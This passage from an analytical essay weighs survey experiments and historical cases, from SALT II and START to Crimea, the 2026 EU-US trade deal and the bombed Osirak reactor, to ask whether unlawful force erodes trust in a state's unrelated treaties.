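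The experiment doesn't show how much distrust carried over to the tariff agreement, because nobody read about good treatment of prisoners and then judged that agreement. The breach lowered Americans' confidence in South Korea by 23.3 points on artifacts, and after the breach they were 10.0 points more confident about tariffs than about artifacts. If they would have been equally confident about both without a breach, it lowered their confidence on tariffs by 23.3 − 10.0 = 13.3 points, more than half the drop on artifacts. If they would have been 10 points more confident about tariffs, the drop was the same for both. If they would have been 13.3 points less confident about tariffs, the breach did not lower their confidence on tariffs.

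Assuming confidence in all three treaties would have been equal without a breach, the breach lowered it by 28.0 points for prisoners, 23.3 for artifacts and 13.3 for tariffs. These figures would put *s*, the chance in the earlier invented example that the same cause drives breaches of two agreements, at about 0.8 for artifacts and just under 0.5 for tariffs. Both values are far from the single-reputation view and from strict segmentation.

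Kim recognized the problem and asked respondents to explain their answers. Americans who judged the more distant treaties tended to say that the subjects were separate, and seldom said that some promises were easier to keep. One respondent expected South Korea to uphold the new deal because the treatment of prisoners was "unrelated". These explanations make it more likely that distrust really did shrink with distance, although people are not always good at explaining their own judgments. Kim's article sometimes implies that a breach left Americans' trust on other subjects untouched, but the experiment can't establish that. The 23.3-point fall was itself on a different subject, though one within the laws of war.

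The tariff agreement also differed from the broken promise only in subject. The Americans were judging a country that had broken a promise to the United States, which put them in the same position as the treaty members in Schmidt's study of withdrawals, and it was members who pulled back. The experiment does not show how Brazilians would have judged a tariff deal with South Korea after the same news.

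### What South Koreans expected Americans to think

Kim asked 1,000 South Koreans to read the same stories and predict how Americans would react. They, too, expected the breach to reduce Americans' confidence, by 12.6 points compared with a good record. After a breach, they expected Americans to be 5.9 points more confident about artifacts than about prisoners, but their predictions for artifacts and tariffs differed by a statistically insignificant 1.7 points. One respondent wrote, "We already lost their trust." Kim warns against comparing the 12.6-point figure with the American one, partly because the translation may have affected the answers.

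South Koreans expected the damage to extend fully to trade, while Americans were more forgiving about trade. Kim concluded that citizens may press their government to obey the law because they fear more damage than would actually occur. The political scientist Shiping Tang had described something similar among leaders, who worry constantly about their own country's reputation but, he argued, do not judge other countries by theirs. If he is right, a government might hold back from an unlawful attack to protect trade deals that the attack would never have endangered.

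However, South Koreans have unusual reasons to worry about what Americans think, because their country relies on the American alliance for its survival. Citizens of a great power considering a strike on a weaker rival might worry much less.

### Rivals and allies

Americans may have been lenient because South Korea is a friend. Mercer argues that people excuse their friends and blame their enemies, and Kim proposed repeating the experiment with a country that respondents saw as an outsider.

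Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, compared a U.S. rival with a U.S. ally. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Half of each group also learned that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. All respondents then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

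News of the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share of respondents who thought they would believe the country fell by 18 percentage points for China and 5 for Japan, though the drop for Japan was not quite statistically significant.

Everyone who judged a given country read about the same buildup, so the fall in trust came from the broken promise and not from the extra weapons. Blandford's historical cases could not separate the two effects. The result is some evidence that breaking a commitment adds to the distrust that alarming conduct causes by itself. It is less certain that violating the ban on force has the same effect. China and Japan had made broad statements of policy, and people may judge a government that abandons such a policy differently from one that violates the UN Charter and claims self-defense.

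Takei also asked whether respondents supported the country's change of policy, wanted to work with its government, trusted its government, and trusted its citizens. Of the eight results, four each for China and Japan, only three showed a significant fall. Willingness to work with the government did not fall significantly for either country, and China's ratings did not fall more than Japan's on any of these questions.

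Americans were bystanders to the Chinese and Japanese promises. They believed both countries less but still wanted to work with them on matters of common concern. This may help explain why states outside an abandoned treaty went on ratifying agreements with the state that left. A government could likewise doubt an attacker's word and still sign a fisheries agreement with it, perhaps with more inspections.

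### Does giving in bring safety?

Takei's respondents rated future commitments in general. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), studied the assurances that accompany threats. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands, which Japan administers. China threatens to harass American forces nearby if the United States refuses and promises peaceful relations if it agrees.

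All respondents read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands. In one version, China had kept to the deal since then, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more. The experiment also varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region.

When China had kept its deal with Vietnam, respondents rated its assurance 0.34 points more credible on a five-point scale and were about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. Keeping the deal did not affect how believable they found its threat. Chinese military superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.40 points and lowered that of the assurance by about 0.18 points.

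China's record with Vietnam affected only the equivalent of state B's second estimate in the earlier example, its chance of being bombed even if it gave up its weapons program. Cheating Vietnam therefore harmed China without benefiting it. Unlawful bombing would probably have a more mixed effect, because it also shows that the attacker is willing to carry out its threats.

Cebul and colleagues argue that powerful states most need a reputation for restraint, because their strength makes others expect further demands. Their reasoning is good, but their experiment doesn't confirm it, since a record of restraint helped China about as much when it was the weaker side as when it was the stronger.

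Takei objected that China was also behaving more aggressively when it broke its deal with Vietnam, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression rather than the broken promise. The objection matters for isolating what illegality adds to the effect of an attack, but less for predicting how people will react to a real attack, which involves both aggression and a broken promise.

Vietnam was a different partner from the United States, but the subject was still control of disputed islands. Kim's experiment kept the partner the same and changed the subject. Distrust carried over in both experiments, but neither changed the partner and the subject together, which a test of the strongest claim about unlawful force would need to do.

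### What violence at home reveals

*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Roseanne McManus, uses experiments to test a bigger inference, from leaders' conduct at home to their conduct in a crisis. In the main experiment, 1,878 respondents read about a dispute over a sea route between the United States and an invented country, Arcadia. Each then saw five profiles of possible Arcadian leaders, with four domestic decisions and one decision in an earlier international crisis, and judged whether each leader would send the navy if the United States imposed a blockade.

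Respondents were 24 percentage points more likely to expect a leader to fight if the leader had used force against protesters, and 26 points more likely if the leader had fought in an earlier crisis. Coming to power in a coup added 11 points, refusing to compromise on a major domestic policy added 7, and going ahead with a controversial university speech added about 2.

In a smaller experiment with 486 people, a Chinese leader had to decide, among other things, how to respond to a terrorist attack. Respondents expected more resolve from a leader who chose a lawful police campaign than from one who gave in to the terrorists, and more still from one who ordered police to burn down a village thought to shelter terrorists. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating lawful from unlawful force, although burning a village is also more violent than an ordinary police campaign.

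Although these results concern resolve rather than promise-keeping, they suggest that ordinary people are willing to reason in the way the single-reputation view requires. About three-quarters of those asked agreed that a coup or a crackdown revealed something about the leader's character, and inference from character is one of the two possible justifications for that view.

Respondents drew stronger conclusions from decisions that resembled a crisis and mattered more to the leader. In the formal model behind the experiments, importance matters because leaders who face high stakes are less likely to be acting for show. But below a minimum level of similarity to a crisis, observers learn nothing, however important the decision was. If that holds for treaties, the gravity of an unlawful attack cannot by itself make it informative about whether the state will keep an agreement on fishing quotas.

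Distrust based on a leader's character should weaken when that leader leaves office. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth argued that reputations attach more strongly to whoever has more influence over the policy. By this reasoning, a strike that a president orders alone should hurt the president's reputation more than one that a legislature debated and approved. According to Cebul and colleagues, they also found that some reputations outlast an administration.

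Distrust of a country's politics may last longer than distrust of its leader. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) surveyed people in several countries about how American politics affects the credibility of American nuclear commitments. They found that public polarization lowered trust whether Republicans or Democrats held power, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*. Brewster expected foreigners to forgive a country once it elected a different kind of leader, but they may be slower to do so if they think the next election could bring the old policy back.

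### Do governments reason like survey respondents?

Treaties are negotiated by officials, who may react differently from survey respondents. Cebul and colleagues expected officials to react in the same direction as the public, and perhaps more strongly, because experienced decision-makers think further ahead and so should care more about what happens after they give in. The respondents who most resembled policymakers, for example in education, gave similar answers to the rest.

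Direct comparisons of elites and the public are also fairly reassuring. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects across 48 paired experiments on the two groups, and Goldfien and colleagues report that he found no detectable difference between their reactions in 88 percent of cases. That figure may slightly overstate the similarity, because elite samples are usually very small, which makes real differences hard to detect. Many of the exceptions came from experiments in which elites and ordinary people guessed at each other's beliefs or behavior. Kim's South Korean respondents were also guessing what other people believed, so their answers are probably a poorer guide to what a government would expect.

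Officials also know far more than a respondent who has read a few paragraphs about one breach. A trade ministry has its own files on how a country has applied earlier tariff agreements, so it learns less from a single breach. Kim chose real countries partly because respondents would have known nothing about an invented one and given too much weight to a single violation. Even so, most Americans presumably knew little about South Korea's treaty record. Officials may therefore separate subjects more sharply than the respondents did, as UN and NATO officials apparently did with America's unpaid dues.

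Governments can also act against their own beliefs about a partner, for example when they need its gas or fear its army. But an angry public can stop a government from signing a treaty that its experts consider safe. Survey respondents face no consequences for what they say, and their answers cannot show the net effect of such pressures.

Nearly all the evidence on how people judge a foreign country's broken promises comes from Americans. Citizens of a small state might reason differently about whether a great power that has bombed another country will honor a trade agreement with them. They have more to fear from the great power but may have less choice about dealing with it.

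Historical evidence about leaders is harder to interpret but involves real decisions. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who studied Mao Zedong's telegrams from the Korean War. Christensen concluded that when American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao became convinced that the United States was aggressive and dismissed its later promises of restraint. Mao reasoned much as the survey respondents did about China and Vietnam. But he was judging a security promise from a country whose army was advancing toward his border, and almost any theory of reputation would predict distrust in that situation.

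## What happened to unrelated agreements after past uses of force?

Survey respondents only imagine an agreement with a country that has misbehaved, but governments have had to decide what to do with real agreements after attacks. For each case, it helps to know which agreement was pending or in force, what changed after the attack, and how soon the agreement recovered. It also matters whether other governments pulled back because they distrusted the attacker, wanted to punish it, or were responding to politics at home.

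The best-documented cases concern nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Arms control is a different subject from an invasion, but both concern security and the treaty partner is the attacker's main rival, so these treaties should be among the first agreements to suffer. Agreements on trade, fishing or gas are a better test of the claim about unrelated agreements, but historians have studied them less. Some of the attacks were also clearer violations than others, and lawyers were more divided over the 1998 strikes on Iraq than over the annexation of Crimea.

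### Two Soviet invasions

In the summer of 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union were about to open the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on long-range nuclear weapons and defenses against them. The Soviet premier, Kosygin (1968), proposed in a letter that the talks begin in Geneva on September 30. The White House planned an August 21 announcement of a summit, according to The Washington Post (1968). On the evening of August 20, the Soviet ambassador told President Johnson that troops were entering Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called off the announcement. He had expected drastic action there to derail arms talks "at least for a time", as he wrote in his memoirs, quoted in CAFE's *A Shattering Moment*.

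The talks opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, more than thirteen months late, and the invasion explains only part of the delay. Documents listed by the State Department's Office of the Historian show that Moscow was still interested in a summit late in 1968 and that American officials kept drafting a joint statement. Richard Nixon opposed a summit, and his election in November made one less likely. In *Несостоявшийся визит Л. Джонсона в СССР (1968 г.) и срыв разрядки*, Pupyshev blames the cancellation of Johnson's visit on both the Czechoslovak crisis and the presidential race. Once in office, Nixon wanted to review American policy first and to tie arms talks to progress on Vietnam and the Middle East. When he was ready in June 1969, the Soviet government took until October to reply.

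None of this looks like a loss of trust in Soviet promises about missiles. Both sides had also long linked arms talks to other disputes. Soviet leaders had delayed the talks by tying them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to the Office of the Historian. Johnson's hope for a deal with Moscow was a compelling reason for his administration's restraint over Czechoslovakia, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2008).

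When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, the Senate had not yet voted on SALT II, a treaty limiting each side's missile launchers and bombers that Carter and Brezhnev had signed in June. On January 3, 1980, the White House (1980) asked the Senate to delay, because an invasion "in defiance of the United Nations Charter" had made it inappropriate to consider the treaty. But Carter maintained in the same statement that ratification was in the national interest, so the invasion had probably not led him to expect the Soviets to cheat.

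The Senate never voted on SALT II, but the treaty was in trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, dated December 17, Carter (1979) was still answering senators' concerns about the treaty's terms and the shifting military balance. General Edward Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations and become a leading critic of the treaty, recalled that it had about 55 votes, well short of the required two-thirds. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, an oral history, he said it had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion. Supporters disagreed, as a newspaper report from that January in the CIA's files shows. Arms control specialists interviewed by Southerland (1980), in *Delay on SALT*, thought the delay made ratification unlikely that year, if it happened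 at all.

Rowny also recalled Carter saying he had learned more about the Soviets in two weeks than in all the time before. This is one of the clearest signs in these cases that an attack changed a leader's opinion of the attacker. Yet the two governments largely kept to SALT II's limits without ratifying it. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, observed it until 1986, by which time it would have expired.

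Carter's other measures were penalties. He stopped the sale of 17 million tons of grain that the Soviet Union wanted, but still allowed the 8 million tons a year guaranteed by a 1975 agreement. Moscow paid for its grain, so American farmers had little to fear from Soviet bad faith, but Soviet livestock needed the feed. By Downs and Jones's test, a cut that targets what the violator needs most is punishment. Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981 to help farmers, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, and the two countries signed a new five-year grain agreement in 1983.

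### Grenada, Nicaragua and the INF Treaty

The United States invaded Grenada in October 1983, and the UN General Assembly voted 108 to 9 to deplore the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law. In early 1984, American agents helped mine Nicaragua's harbors.

On November 23, 1983, about a month after the United States invaded Grenada, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The arrival of new American missiles in West Germany appears to explain the walkout better than Grenada does, since the Soviet government had long threatened to leave if they arrived. Talks resumed in March 1985, while the United States was still backing the Nicaraguan rebels. In December 1987, about a year and a half after the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over Nicaragua, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear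 Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles and let each country inspect the other's bases.

Britain had more reason than Moscow to revise its opinion of the United States. Grenada belonged to the Commonwealth, and Washington had barely consulted Britain before invading. Britain was about to receive American cruise missiles under an understanding that the two governments would decide jointly on their use. Opposition members of Parliament asked why anyone should rely on that understanding after Grenada. They inferred only that Washington might again fail to consult Britain. The British government did not change its policy, and the missiles arrived on schedule in November.

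### Iraq, Kosovo and START II

In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have cut each country's strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500. The Senate approved it in 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, kept putting it off. In late 1998 the prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, lobbied deputies in closed hearings, and the Carnegie Endowment (1998) judged the chances of approval "higher than ever before". Most commentators expected the treaty to pass on December 18 or 25, according to the Acronym Institute's *START Vote Delayed Over Iraq* (1998). Then American and British aircraft began four days of strikes on Iraq, and the Duma postponed the vote.

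Ratification of START II stalled again three months later. President Boris Yeltsin submitted a ratification bill on March 22, 1999, for a debate on April 2. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, and the treaty lost its momentum, according to the Arms Control Association.

The timing makes it very likely that the strikes caused both postponements, but the strikes explain much less of the seven years between signature and approval. The treaty had been before the Duma for more than three years when the first strikes began. Cerniello's *Duma Drafts Resolution Then Postpones Vote on START II* lists concerns over the treaty's provisions and NATO's enlargement among the earlier causes of delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, many deputies wanted a plan to pay for Russia's remaining nuclear forces before approving the treaty.

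The treaty was also one of the few ways a weak parliament could put pressure on the Kremlin. The Jamestown Foundation notes that deputies had shelved it in spring 1998 after Yeltsin abruptly dismissed his prime minister, which had nothing to do with American conduct. It called the delays over Iraq and Kosovo the latest pretexts. On December 17, 1998, the day after the first strikes on Iraq, Kudrik (1998) reported a deputy as saying that the left would use the bombing to delay a decision further. The Duma postponed the treaty again in December 1999, months after the Kosovo war had ended. A newly elected Duma, in which the Communists and their allies were weaker, approved it in April 2000.

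"Pretext" may go too far, since the two scheduled votes were real and anger over Yugoslavia was widespread in Russia. Still, Russian deputies' one specific fear about an American promise was that the United States would abandon the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and build defenses against their missiles. They made START II conditional on that treaty. When the United States left it in June 2002, Russia declared itself free of START II the next day, so START II never took effect. The deputies' fear came from American missile defense plans and would have existed without either bombing campaign.

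Treaties already in force did better. The United States and Russia kept making the cuts required by the older START I treaty and completed them in December 2001.

China's response to the Kosovo war is a rare example involving trade. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. China broke off several dialogues with the United States and let negotiations over its entry into the WTO lapse. The negotiations resumed in September, and the two governments reached a deal on November 15. The bombing killed Chinese citizens, so China was retaliating as a victim, and its retaliation lasted about as long as it could put off a deal it badly wanted.

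### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by the end of 2012. The Senate approved it 95 to 0 on March 6, 2003. A week later the Duma's defense committee recommended approving it by the end of the month, according to the Acronym Institute's *Duma Postpones Ratification of Moscow Treaty on Eve of US-Led War* (2003). On March 18, with an invasion of Iraq imminent, the Duma postponed the treaty. Its stated reason was disagreement with the American decision, according to Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*.

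Russian politicians were unusually open about their motives. *Russia/Iraq/U-S* (McAdams, 2003) reported that the foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, supported waiting until the fighting stopped to ratify the treaty. The Duma's speaker feared that a debate would become "a large political rally", according to SpaceDaily. Vladimir Lukin, a deputy speaker, argued on the website of his party, Yabloko, that the treaty benefited Russia as much as the United States. His colleague Alexei Arbatov told RFE/RL (2003) that its importance was symbolic, as a sign of normal relations, and that Washington had the greater stake in it. Delaying a symbolic treaty for a few weeks let Russia protest without giving up much.

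The Russian Duma approved the nuclear arms treaty on May 14, 2003, by 294 votes to 134, two weeks after President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat in Iraq. VOA's *Russian Duma Ratifies Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) put the delay at nearly two months. American troops still occupied Iraq, and the text of the treaty had not changed. The end of major combat would have given deputies little reason to trust American promises again, so a loss of trust seems an unlikely explanation for the delay.

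Governments that had opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq kept signing agreements with the United States. Chile, which had refused to support the invasion while on the Security Council, signed a free trade agreement with Washington on June 6, 2003. The only visible penalty fell on Chile, whose ministers had to sign in Miami, while Singapore, which had supported the war, signed its trade agreement at the White House.

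The European Union signed an extradition agreement with the United States on June 25, 2003, three months after the invasion of Iraq. It allows a European state to hand over a suspect on condition that the person will not be executed. France and Germany had led the opposition to the war, yet they and their partners were still willing to rely on an American promise not to execute a suspect. This is some of the best evidence that trust in unrelated commitments survived, although the courts and diplomats who handle extraditions also had a long record of American conduct to go by.

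Libya made a security agreement with the United States and Britain after they invaded Iraq. Its envoys approached British intelligence around the start of the war, and on December 19, 2003, it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Bush presented this as a result of the invasion. Fear may well have hurried the decision, but Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999 and had sought for years to end the sanctions imposed over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie. The Security Council lifted the UN sanctions in September 2003, after Libya had agreed to compensate the victims' families, and Washington let the resolution pass. Muammar Gaddafi therefore had recent evidence that he could gain from a bargain with the two governments, and he probably learned more about his own prospects from that than from the fate of Iraq.

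### Crimea and Ukraine

Russia annexed Crimea on March 18, 2014. The New START treaty of 2010 was then in force. It limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A Russian defense official had suggested halting the inspections in response to Western pressure. The inspections continued, both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years.

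Negotiators from Iran and six powers, including Russia and the United States, were meeting in Vienna on the day Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. A Russian deputy foreign minister hinted the next day that Moscow might use the Iran talks as leverage. It did not, and the talks produced the nuclear deal of July 2015. That December, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. The United States accepted this arrangement while it was punishing Russia for seizing Crimea, but doing so took little trust because international inspectors could confirm that the uranium had left Iran, and Russia already had far more than it needed.

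After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the EU suspended talks with Russia on visas and a new partnership agreement, and later imposed sanctions. Russia still secured major gas agreements, which require considerable trust. China signed a thirty-year gas contract with Russia in May 2014. In September 2015, large German, Austrian, French and Anglo-Dutch companies signed an agreement with Russia's state-controlled Gazprom to build Nord Stream 2, a second pipeline system under the Baltic Sea. Poland and the Baltic states objected that it would make Europe more dependent on Russia.

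Germany took part in sanctions against Russia over the annexation of Crimea while increasing its reliance on Russian gas. A country that distrusts a supplier reduces its exposure, so Germany still trusted Russia on gas, as a strict theory of separate reputations would predict. German ministers turned out to be wrong in the summer of 2022, when Gazprom cut and then stopped deliveries through the first Nord Stream pipeline. The annexation had been a better warning about gas than most buyers had thought, presumably because the same quarrel with the West lay behind both the annexation and the cutoff.

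After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia was the first to pull back from New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. The two countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that Western travel restrictions gave the United States an unfair advantage. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but his government said it would keep to the warhead limits. The United States, which had pressed for inspections to resume, responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement. The invasion clearly contributed to that, but it did so because Russia tied the treaty to the war and relations collapsed generally. The United States would have gone on inspecting Russia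 even though it considered Russia a criminal aggressor.

Agreements less related to the war had mixed outcomes, and Russia suspended or canceled several in retaliation for sanctions. In August 2023 Putin suspended much of Russia's double taxation treaties with 38 countries it considered unfriendly. In early 2024 Russia canceled a 1956 agreement that had let British boats fish in the Barents Sea. The seven other members of the Arctic Council, which deals mainly with the environment and scientific research, stopped attending its meetings a week after the invasion and later resumed some projects without Russia.

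Norway continued to set cod quotas jointly with Russia every year after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It belongs to NATO, borders Russia and joined most of the EU's sanctions, so it hardly trusted the Russian government in general. It also restricted Russian fishing vessels to three ports and inspected them more closely, mainly because it feared sabotage and spying. But it kept the quota agreement because cod migrate between the two countries' waters, and either country could ruin the stock by overfishing.

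### Venezuela, Greenland and Iran in 2026

When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, the European Parliament was preparing to approve legislation for a trade deal that the EU and the United States had reached the previous July at Turnberry, Scotland. The EU would abolish tariffs on American industrial goods, and the United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. Thirteen days after the raid, lawmakers were still "on the cusp of finalizing" the deal, according to Bloomberg's *EU Parliament Eyes Tying US Trade Deal Approval to Greenland* (2026). Many of them may have disapproved of the raid, but it had not stopped the legislation.

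President Trump's threats to take over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, interrupted the European Parliament's approval of the EU-US trade deal. By January 16, members of Parliament were considering making their approval depend on his backing down. The next day he announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. On January 21 the trade committee suspended its work, and its chair, Bernd Lange, said that the threats had left it "no alternative", as WSFL's *EU halts approval of US trade deal over Trump's threat of tariffs* reported. Trump withdrew the tariffs that same day and had also said that he would not use force. The committee resumed work on February 4. Its condition, according to the European Parliament's *EU-US trade legislation*, was that the United States respect the EU's territorial integrity and the terms of the deal.

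The Greenland episode was not a use-of-force violation, because no attack took place. The reaction was mostly coercion, with a clear demand and a quick end, though distrust played some part. Manfred Weber, who leads the largest group in the European Parliament, said there would be no ratification until Washington had clarified "the question of reliability" (Singh 2026, *'Left with no alternative'*). But Trump had just threatened tariffs that would have broken the trade deal itself, so Weber had reason to doubt American trade promises without inferring anything from Greenland.

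The second freeze lasted longer. On February 20 the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law did not permit many of Trump's tariffs, which removed the tool he had used to negotiate and carry out the deal. The committee postponed its vote again. On February 28 the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran. The committee approved the legislation on March 19, and the full Parliament approved the main proposal by 417 votes to 154 on March 26, less than four weeks into a war that most international lawyers considered illegal.

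Parliament's version would have let the EU suspend the deal if Washington threatened a member state's territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EU lawmakers approve trade deal with U.S., but add safeguards* (2026). The clause was dropped in negotiations with national governments. Babel's *The EU has finally agreed to lift tariffs on certain goods* (2026), relaying Politico, quoted an official who said that member states wanted to keep anything other than trade out of the agreement. Trump had also threatened a 25 percent tariff on European cars, and the war had raised energy prices, so a trade dispute would have hurt Europe more. The war may therefore have made the EU more eager to settle with one of the countries that started it.

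European negotiators used the remaining safeguards to hedge against further American breaches on trade, in response to past American conduct in the same area. The tariff cuts expire at the end of 2029, nearly a year after Trump is due to leave office, and the EU can suspend them if Washington keeps its tariffs on goods containing European steel and aluminum above 15 percent. European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing* (2026) explains that the steel provision responded to the United States adding 407 product categories to its metal tariffs in August 2025. Parliament gave final approval on June 16 by 440 votes to 151, and EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reported the governments' formal adoption nine days later.

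Evidence from other third states is limited. After the Venezuela raid, Trump suggested that American forces might act against drug cartels in Mexico, but FGS Global's *U.S. intervention in Venezuela reshapes hemispheric security, energy competition and regional alignment* observes that Mexico's president had little room to respond because the country relies so heavily on American trade. Iran's agreements with Washington did collapse. In July it suspended a memorandum that had halted the fighting, according to LB.ua's *Іран оголосив про вихід із мирних угод із США* (2026), but Iran was the victim of the attacks, and the memorandum concerned the war itself.

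### Why adversaries who distrust each other can keep a verified treaty

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held up better than the two governments' opinions of each other. SALT II, INF and New START all let each side check on the other. Under SALT II, each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each country. Under New START, inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic.

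Verification can reduce how much a state loses when its treaty partner cheats. Suppose a state gains 10 from a treaty if the other side complies and loses 90 if the other side cheats undetected. It should sign only if it thinks the risk of cheating is below 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 percent. If inspections would expose cheating early enough to limit the loss to 10, the state can accept any risk below 50 percent. If an invasion then raises its estimate of the risk from 8 percent to 30 percent, it should stay in the treaty only if the treaty provides for inspections.

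These invented figures leave out other factors that help. Neither superpower could gain much by hiding a few dozen warheads when the other had thousands. Each could answer a violation in kind, and each saved money by knowing the size of the other's arsenal. Rivals also learned less from an attack because they already assumed the worst. Soviet leaders, for example, distrusted Reagan before the invasion of Grenada.

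The Moscow Treaty appears to be an exception because it had no verification rules of its own, but START I's inspections, which were to continue until December 2009, gave both governments most of the information they wanted.

Treaty inspectors need visas, flights and permission to enter, so a government that wants to use a treaty as leverage can stop inspections, as Russia did with New START. Satellites can count missiles, but no inspector can confirm that a state will refrain from bombing a country next year. The survival of arms treaties is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will believe an attacker's promise not to attack again.

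### Why surviving agreements are weak proof of surviving trust

A verified treaty survives as long as each side's estimated risk of cheating by the other stays below a fairly high threshold, so its survival shows only that the risk estimates stayed below that threshold. In the invented example, an observer who saw the treaty continue would learn that the estimated risk was still below 50 percent, but not that it had risen from 8 to 30 percent.

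Agreements also survive when neither side can do without them. Under a contract that began in 2020, Russian gas kept flowing across Ukraine to Europe through almost three years of full-scale war, until the contract ran out at the end of 2024 and Ukraine declined to renew it. Ukraine did not trust Russia, but it wanted the fees and its European neighbors wanted the gas. In July 2022, the American and Russian space agencies agreed to carry each other's astronauts to the International Space Station, which neither could easily run alone.

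Outcomes also depend on whether an agreement is already in force. One in force continues unless someone ends it, while a pending one needs a government or parliament to act, which gives opponents a date on which to object. Most of the delays in these cases affected pending agreements, so looking only at treaties in force would underestimate how much an attack disturbs negotiations. But many pending treaties would have stalled without any attack, as START II had for years, so looking only at those would overestimate the effect.

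A list of treaties doesn't show every effect. Norway kept its fishing agreement with Russia but tightened controls at its ports. Governments may also quietly decide not to propose an agreement to a state that has just invaded its neighbor.

Better evidence of trust comes from new agreements that a government cannot quickly leave and that depend on promises it cannot check. The 2003 extradition agreement and the Nord Stream 2 contract come closest. In both, Europeans became newly dependent on promises from a country that many of them believed had recently used force unlawfully. The best evidence that unlawful force damages trust would be a clear refusal to make such an agreement, on a subject far removed from the war, by a distant state with no quarrel of its own. None of these cases contains one, but that is only moderately informative, because such a state might have turned down a contract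 or asked for a larger deposit without explaining why, and historians have mostly studied the superpowers and their missiles.

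## Can a state bomb a weapons program and then negotiate limits on it?

If a state bombs a rival's weapons program and then proposes limits on it, the attack and the agreement concern the same subject, so even Downs and Jones's theory of separate reputations predicts distrust. The rival has to decide whether giving up the program would keep it safe.

### Two bombed reactors

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting its nuclear sites. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487. The resolution called the attack a serious threat to the IAEA's whole inspection system and asked Israel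 to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. Israel has never opened its reactor at Dimona to them.

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq stayed in the NPT and kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites while it built a secret program to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb by then. Even if the raid delayed the bomb, it made ordinary inspections less useful, because Iraq moved the work to places that inspectors did not visit.

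In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site and let inspectors see it once, in June 2008. The inspectors found uranium particles, and Syria refused them another visit. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, which took no action.

Yet in May 2008, eight months after the strike, Israel and Syria announced indirect peace talks through Turkey. The talks mostly concerned the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and they ended when Israel attacked Gaza that December. Syria was evidently willing to bargain with the state that had bombed it, at least over land it wanted back and where it could see for itself whether Israeli troops had left.

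Israel never tried to negotiate limits on either country's nuclear program, so neither case shows whether a bombed state would accept them. The United States has tried with Iran.

### Iran before the strikes

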